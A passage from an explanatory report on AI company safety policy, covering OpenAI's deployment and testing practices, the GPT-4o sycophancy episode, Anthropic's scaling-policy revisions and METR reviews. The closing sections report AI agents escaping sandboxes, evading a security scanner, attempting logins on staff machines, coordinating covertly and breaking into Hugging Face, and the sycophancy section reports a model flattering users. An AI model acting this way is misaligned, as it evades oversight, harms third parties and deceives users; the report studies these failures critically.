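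In March 2025, OpenAI built a general argument on this experience in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The document begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. If that were true, developers could learn little about AGI from today's systems, and could practice only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, when it applied "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power.

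OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Each system then resembles the next, so developers can study the current one to learn how to make its successor safe. Some of what they need to know appears only in real use. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. The company concludes that, if progress is continuous in this way, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

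Continuity supports only part of this conclusion. If progress is smooth, lessons from one model probably apply to the next, but a developer can learn many of those lessons in private, as Cornell did. Smooth progress also isn't evidence that people can recover from a harm. An ability can improve gradually while its consequences change abruptly. For example, a model that gets slightly better at each step of a long cyberattack may go from always failing at some step to sometimes completing the attack.

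OpenAI concedes some of this. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model produced. In 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

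Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but objected to its account of OpenAI's history. He had helped write the GPT-2 announcement and the May update. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step, and security experts had thanked it for its care. Brundage denied that any of this depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

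The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI justified its decision by citing spam, impersonation and fake news, none of which requires a jump to AGI. One remark from the time fits the company's later account better. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So GPT-2 was partly practice for AGI, though people can practice for AGI without believing that it will arrive suddenly.

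Brundage worried more about what the new history would justify. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act". Without such evidence, the company would keep releasing models. Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Whether a company should delay a model can depend heavily on the burden of proof. Suppose that a delay would cost $50 million, that releasing the model now might cause $10 billion of harm, and that the delay would prevent this harm. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 0.5 per cent ($50 million ÷ $10 billion). A company that delays only when harm is more likely than not accepts a risk a hundred times as high. Much less caution is justified for a model that is likely to produce nothing worse than spam, so OpenAI could be right about GPT-2 and still draw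 the wrong lesson for stronger models.

In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later warned that people who imagine future risks are often wrong about their timing, scale and severity, and that this is a big problem when they use those risks to justify policy now. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 that GPT-2 would prove harmless. He supports iterative deployment for current models, provided developers also use it to work out when to stop. He would allow faster releases when a company keeps control of the model and can switch it off, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

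Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Short development cycles can therefore help if each step is small, but they also leave less time to check how large a step is.

### From six months of testing to a few days

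On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days with o3, a much more capable model that OpenAI was about to release. Sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One person involved in testing o3 said that the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important.

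OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time without losing evidence, because a computer can run thousands of known questions overnight. A test that once took a month may be just as good when it takes a day.

Quick tests help less with dangers that nobody has thought of. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* describes how testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. After that, they could write quick tests for those capabilities and run them on every later model. But a tester who has only a few days with a new model will probably miss a danger that takes two months to find. The shorter schedule is therefore safest when a model's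 risks resemble those of its predecessor, and no one can be sure of that before testing it.

One slow test checks whether someone could adapt a model for work on biological weapons. Testers give a copy of the model extra training on specialised data and measure how much it improves. The Middlebury group did something similar when it trained GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had committed to running such tests, but The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the Financial Times's finding that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, gave such a result only for GPT-4o, which was already several months old. Heidecke's colleagues pointed out that no standard required the tests.

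A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also complained that the company tested checkpoints but released versions it had developed further. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its safety report for o1, a model from December 2024, gives an idea of what it meant. According to a copy of the text, *Scope of testing*, OpenAI tested for the most severe risks on a "near-final" checkpoint. It then trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better, and judged that the earlier results still applied because the underlying model was the same. It ran its more routine safety tests on the released version.

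This may have been a reasonable judgement about o1's knowledge of biology, which a little training in formatting is unlikely to change much. It is less reassuring about behaviour, because later training can change how a model treats its users even when the underlying model stays the same, as OpenAI found two weeks after the report.

No law required OpenAI to test for longer. It had made voluntary commitments to the US and British governments, and it decided for itself when it had tested enough. That same month it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

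### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The cause was in reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets. For the April update, they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can favor sycophancy because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal and other changes together weakened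 the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses at a weight of one third, so a small adjustment that crosses that point switches training from favouring honesty to favouring flattery.

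The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher data. OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. Kelts and Sharma had warned that in Agile development, teams approve their own pieces and nobody sees what the pieces do together. Here the pieces were changes to a single model, and OpenAI did test them together before release, but its tests did not measure the problem the combination caused.

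The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company's safety tests, which could block a release, focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, and users liked the new version. A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds that engineers had tried several candidates and the winner, known internally as HH, also brought people back to ChatGPT more often.

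Only the human testers noticed a problem. OpenAI asks experienced staff to chat with each new model in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. Accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If the second account is right, OpenAI had detected the fault before release and went ahead anyway. Even by its own account, OpenAI had a warning from experts and a favourable result from users, and chose to believe the users, which it later described as "the wrong call".

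OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. Staff monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that it was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days, whereas regulators have taken years to withdraw a harmful chemical.

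OpenAI therefore learned something from the public that its tests had missed, and it could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own computers. But it had also gathered users' reactions in the A/B test, and the result was misleading. A larger test would not have helped, because adding users would have reduced only the random error, and people who enjoy flattery would still have rated it highly.

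The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after *n* tests with no reported failures has the same weakness, because it assumes that users recognise every failure. If they recognise only a fraction *d* of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). After 10,000 such tests, the limit is 0.03 per cent if users recognise every failure, but 3 per cent if they recognise only one in a hundred. If they mistake every failure for good service, the tests set no limit.

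Some harms also take time to appear. In its first explanation on 29 April, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone may give a thumbs-up to advice that they regret a month later. Restoring the old model could not bring back a job or a friendship that someone had given up with the new one's encouragement. If 250 million people used the update and one in 10,000 of them was weighing such a decision, the update reached 25,000 of these people in a few days.

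The rollback did not entirely remove the problem, because the restored March version was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder. People complained loudly about the April model because its flattery was absurd, but a milder tendency to agree could continue without much protest. Public feedback works best on faults that annoy people, and a company that returns to its previous model after each mistake keeps the faults its users had grown used to.

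OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to its expert testers' judgment, and in some cases to let volunteers try new versions early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, having learned that every launch is significant when so many people ask one system for personal advice.

Most importantly, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, and to act on its testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". For these faults, it had accepted a burden of proof close to the one Brundage had asked for eight weeks earlier, since staff would no longer need conclusive evidence of harm to stop a launch, although the company still decides whether their doubts are serious enough.

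## Anthropic's scaling policy and the removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic tried to decide in advance how much safety work was enough, whereas OpenAI decided model by model when it had tested enough. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules that linked dangerous abilities to safeguards, and promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies had adopted similar policies since the first RSP, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

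### A pause written in advance

The first RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. At ASL-3 these include classifiers, separate AI models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. They also include tighter security around the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the threshold, it would pause development and deployment.

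Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This was risk avoidance, but only while the safeguards were missing. Like NIST's advice on when to stop, it covered training as well as release.

Such a rule needs tests that give warning before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic originally planned to test at least every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing with gains in training efficiency. The tests had to leave a sixfold margin, so that if a model trained with effective compute *C* passed, a model trained with 6*C* should still fall short of the threshold. The next test would come at 4*C*, leaving a factor of 1.5 to spare. On paper, this solves the problem of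 test results that lag behind the latest model.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and had sometimes left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it try a task several times. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

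Version 2.0 therefore dropped the sixfold margin and extended the interval between full assessments to six months. The three-month schedule had pushed staff to test more often but less well. Anthropic also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. The new version was stricter in requiring staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

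The rule took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards. The safeguards were ready, so it did not have to pause. Eight days before it released Claude 4 that month, Anthropic had made the requirements slightly easier to meet with version 2.2 of the policy, which no longer required ASL-3 security to keep out sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone trying to make a weapon was more likely to get help by jailbreaking the public model than by having an employee steal the weights.

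By then Anthropic was saying that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", meaning that safeguards should grow with the danger, the rules should change as the company learns, and other developers should be able to copy them. Improving tests every few months is good risk management, but iteration is hard to combine with a promise to pause, because a company that can revise the conditions for a pause may never have to carry it out.

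### Separating commitments from recommendations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table paraphrases both lists from the latest edition, version 3.4 (2026).

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
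| Significantly help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by hostile states |
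| Sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on it heavily | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, test alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that states, malicious employees and the models themselves will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |

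Anthropic expects to keep following its recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in safety practices. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It gave up future protections, including security against theft by states, which the old policy had reserved for a higher level.

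Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and dropped its references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category. It gave no explanation in the new policy. Six weeks later, in its best-known act of restraint that year, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was skilled at finding security holes, a danger the policy no longer covered.

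Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to grade its own progress openly and to avoid lowering a goal merely because it can't reach it. One goal was to build an internal method that could get past its own weapons classifiers at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system. This is real progress on a measurable problem, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

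The more important addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. In each report, Anthropic describes its evidence and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve it beforehand only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make its own risk matter less.

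Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusion. The company describes broader external review as a goal. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism if they protect confidential information.

An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to delay. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can. Anthropic will also try to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily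 delay to do so.

The revised policy does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. A clear lead, one condition for a delay, was unlikely, since Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day in February 2026. The other condition would fail if even one developer had weak safeguards.

### Revisions since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, even if no rule requires it. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic must disclose any redactions. It may also restrict the complete report to as few as 200 employees, whereas staff with ordinary clearance were previously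 entitled to see it. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as current.

Anthropic put the most work into defining the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would produce two years' progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

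Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose that rate was ninefold a year, and gains from other sources then shrink so that progress without AI would be only threefold, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the speed of progress, since ninefold is two threefold gains in one year, yet the threshold is not crossed because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic set this requirement because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady rate may stay steady. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define, and it has reworked the definition twice in four months, which makes the threshold hard to use as a fixed limit.

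### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause helps depends on how competitors respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 6. If the most careful one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4. If its customers and staff move to the other two, which then rush ahead and add 3.5 points each, the total rises to 7. But suppose the careful company's next model would add 10 points instead of 2. The total is 14 without a pause and 7 with one, even if the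 others rush. Anthropic's argument is therefore weakest when its own model is much more dangerous than the others, unless a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, had argued for it inside the company for about a year. He thought the old rules distorted judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very costly pause with little benefit to the public. Everyone involved therefore had a reason to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic's conclusions had been unreasonable, but said he had felt this pressure.

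Karnofsky also found that the thresholds were not clear lines. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company may spend a long time between these two points, and Karnofsky feared that pausing during that time would look like a false alarm. This is a fair objection to using a pause as a warning to governments, but a weaker one to using it as a precaution, since precautions are taken before the evidence is conclusive.

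Karnofsky's remaining complaint was about priorities. He thought that securing a model's weights against the best-resourced states within a couple of years would have meant stopping or nearly stopping development, possibly for years. Staff therefore had to choose between efforts that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary improvements that would never meet the standard. He argued that goals work best when people can reach them with effort.

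Karnofsky's example of a goal that worked was making the models resist attempts to trick them into helping with weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and he believed they would not have done so without something like the RSP. He attributed their cooperation mostly to the public goal and the embarrassment of missing it, and hoped the Roadmap would have a similar effect. But staff reached that goal under a policy that also threatened to stop the company's work, so the example can't show how well embarrassment works alone.

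### Whether the old commitment was ever a constraint

Critics argue that a promise counts for little if whoever made it can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. In October 2026, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made this one of his criticisms of Anthropic, objecting that version 3 abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also named sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos.

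The timing gives the critics some support. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show in detail how it had reduced the risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

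Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, so it had not simply avoided the work. Karnofsky's long campaign also makes it unlikely that one test result caused the rewrite. Still, Anthropic removed the commitment just as it was about to require something, and outsiders can't tell from the timing whether the change was a sincere correction or a convenient one.

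Williams and Freund were unhappy with version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without offering the same openness. But they had already thought a real pause was unlikely. The old policy had an escape clause, which at first covered extreme emergencies and later covered any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than this.

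They consider whether Anthropic should have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last as the most honest, and add that using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. Their argument is persuasive if the only choice was between a promise that Anthropic would break and no promise at all. They also point to a middle course, in which Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain level.

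### No stated tolerance for risk

Neither the old policy nor the new one fits established risk management very well. Both lack the stated risk tolerance that NIST asks for, and both rely on capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues contrasted with the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

In the old RSP, Anthropic promised to keep risk "below acceptable levels". In the new one, it aims to keep risk "reliably low" across the industry. Anthropic attaches no probability to either phrase. One reader might take "low" to mean a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and another 1 in 100,000. Both could accept the same Risk Report while disagreeing by a factor of a thousand about how much risk it permits.

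The lack of good estimates for AI catastrophes partly explains the omission, but a company can say how much risk it will accept without measuring the risk precisely. Outsiders could then at least ask whether the evidence is strong enough to show that the risk is within that limit. A report on whether the benefits justify the risk is less useful to readers who don't know how the company weighs the two, and Anthropic has published no scale for this.

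### METR's reviews

Anthropic tried out the new kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot and has since reviewed parts of both full reports. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

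In its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has escaped detection, and that if they do, its precautions are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

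In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

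An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as developers make models more capable, which they try to do in every development cycle. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, a 10 per cent chance that such a model could do serious harm unnoticed, and a 40 per cent chance that the precautions would then fail. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.08 per cent. If the next model certainly has the ability to do such harm and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk rises tenfold to 0.8 per cent.

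The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or black out passages. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion at its request.

METR had much more access for its work on automated research, which it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could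 help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations had seen the evidence but were unsure how to interpret it.

Two weeks later, just before its IPO, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the RSP. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The old policy tied stronger safeguards to a pause. Under the new one, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold triggers logging, tests and reports, but it triggers a delay only if one of the conditions about competitors also holds.

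### Whether reports can replace a stopping rule

A stopping rule specifies in advance what a company must do in response to a particular finding. A Risk Report presents a finding, and the company's leaders then decide how to respond. When Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", no rule required it to do anything differently.

Reports reveal facts that a simple rule might not. In August Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Since 2024 the policy had allowed lighter safeguards for trusted users if access controls and monitoring made up for them, so the danger depended on how well Anthropic vetted and monitored the contractors. Mowshowitz's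 *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case of AI agents with access to sensitive resources running unmonitored and unrestricted. Anthropic could have kept such things to itself, and Mowshowitz credits the reports with revealing them.

The contractor case also shows that this kind of correction can be slow. While the filters were off, Anthropic released four main models, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, and published its first full Risk Report. Its promise to keep ASL-3 protections in place is among the firmest in version 3.0, but it did not by itself ensure that the protections were running everywhere. A promise to pause would not have ensured this either.

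Anthropic releases between one and a half and three main models for each report, based on 2026's average of 58 days between main releases. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. These updates narrow the gap, but the analysis of an internal model may appear after weeks of use. Outside scrutiny takes longer. METR raised its doubt about the early-warning threshold 113 days after the date that the August report covered. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 during that period and Fable 5.2 four days after METR raised the doubt.

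A stopping rule would not remove the problem of weak evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. A pause that depends on a measurement nobody can make may never begin, or may begin for the wrong reason. Anthropic's failure to establish its sixfold margin was an early example of this problem.

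Anthropic has also held back when no rule required it to, as it did with Mythos Preview. Cotra notes that the company reported slowing some reinforcement learning in 2026 after a series of misalignment incidents. It introduced delays of its own in November, the same month that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described its voluntary steps. These decisions support Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But they depended on the judgement of managers who could have decided otherwise, and who now also answer to public shareholders.

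Regular reports could work more like a stopping rule if Anthropic attached consequences to them. For example, Anthropic could wait to use a new model in its own research until an outside reviewer agreed that the evidence supported the risk estimate, with a time limit so that a slow reviewer could not block that use indefinitely. This would not require an exact probability of catastrophe or a permanent definition of a threshold. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a reviewer may publish a disagreement, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may go ahead anyway.

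## OpenAI's 2026 testing incidents and the slowdown of Astra

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a similar rule. Its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the most dangerous level of ability until the company has set safeguards for that level. OpenAI first acted on this rule in August, with a model called Astra. By then, two incidents had shown that its models could cause trouble before any decision about releasing them.

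### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited internal use while monitoring the results. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then behaved in ways that no pre-deployment evaluation had caught. It often kept looking for a way around restrictions that would have led earlier models to stop and return to the user.

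In one case the model was working on a public benchmark that ranks ways of training a small language model by how few steps they need. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's rules, after spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept it off the public internet. In another case it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model evaded the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

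OpenAI's controls checked each action separately, then allowed it, blocked it or asked the user to approve it. Over hours or days of work, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

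OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much "considerably more" means. What it considers low severity is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out.

The GitHub submission was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back. Although staff closed it quickly, other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

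OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that the episode supported iterative deployment, which it had defended the year before as a way to make AI safer. The episode was a good case for that approach because the model's few users worked for the company that could switch it off, and OpenAI fixed the problems before giving anyone more access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators traced a break-in at another company to OpenAI's own models.

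### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, were taking a test at the time.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software by having it exploit flaws in programs to retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests and turned off the classifiers that would normally block such requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from its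 main series, also took part.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left each other notes on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and divided up the work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a total of thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages. When the agents got stuck, they looked for the answers on other companies' systems.

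Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The others let the agents run code on dozens of the company's servers, take full control of one, and obtain a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data to a public page. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

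They gained nothing by it. Most of the agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they had read that the test also checks whether a model exploited the intended flaw, which OpenAI's version did not do. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

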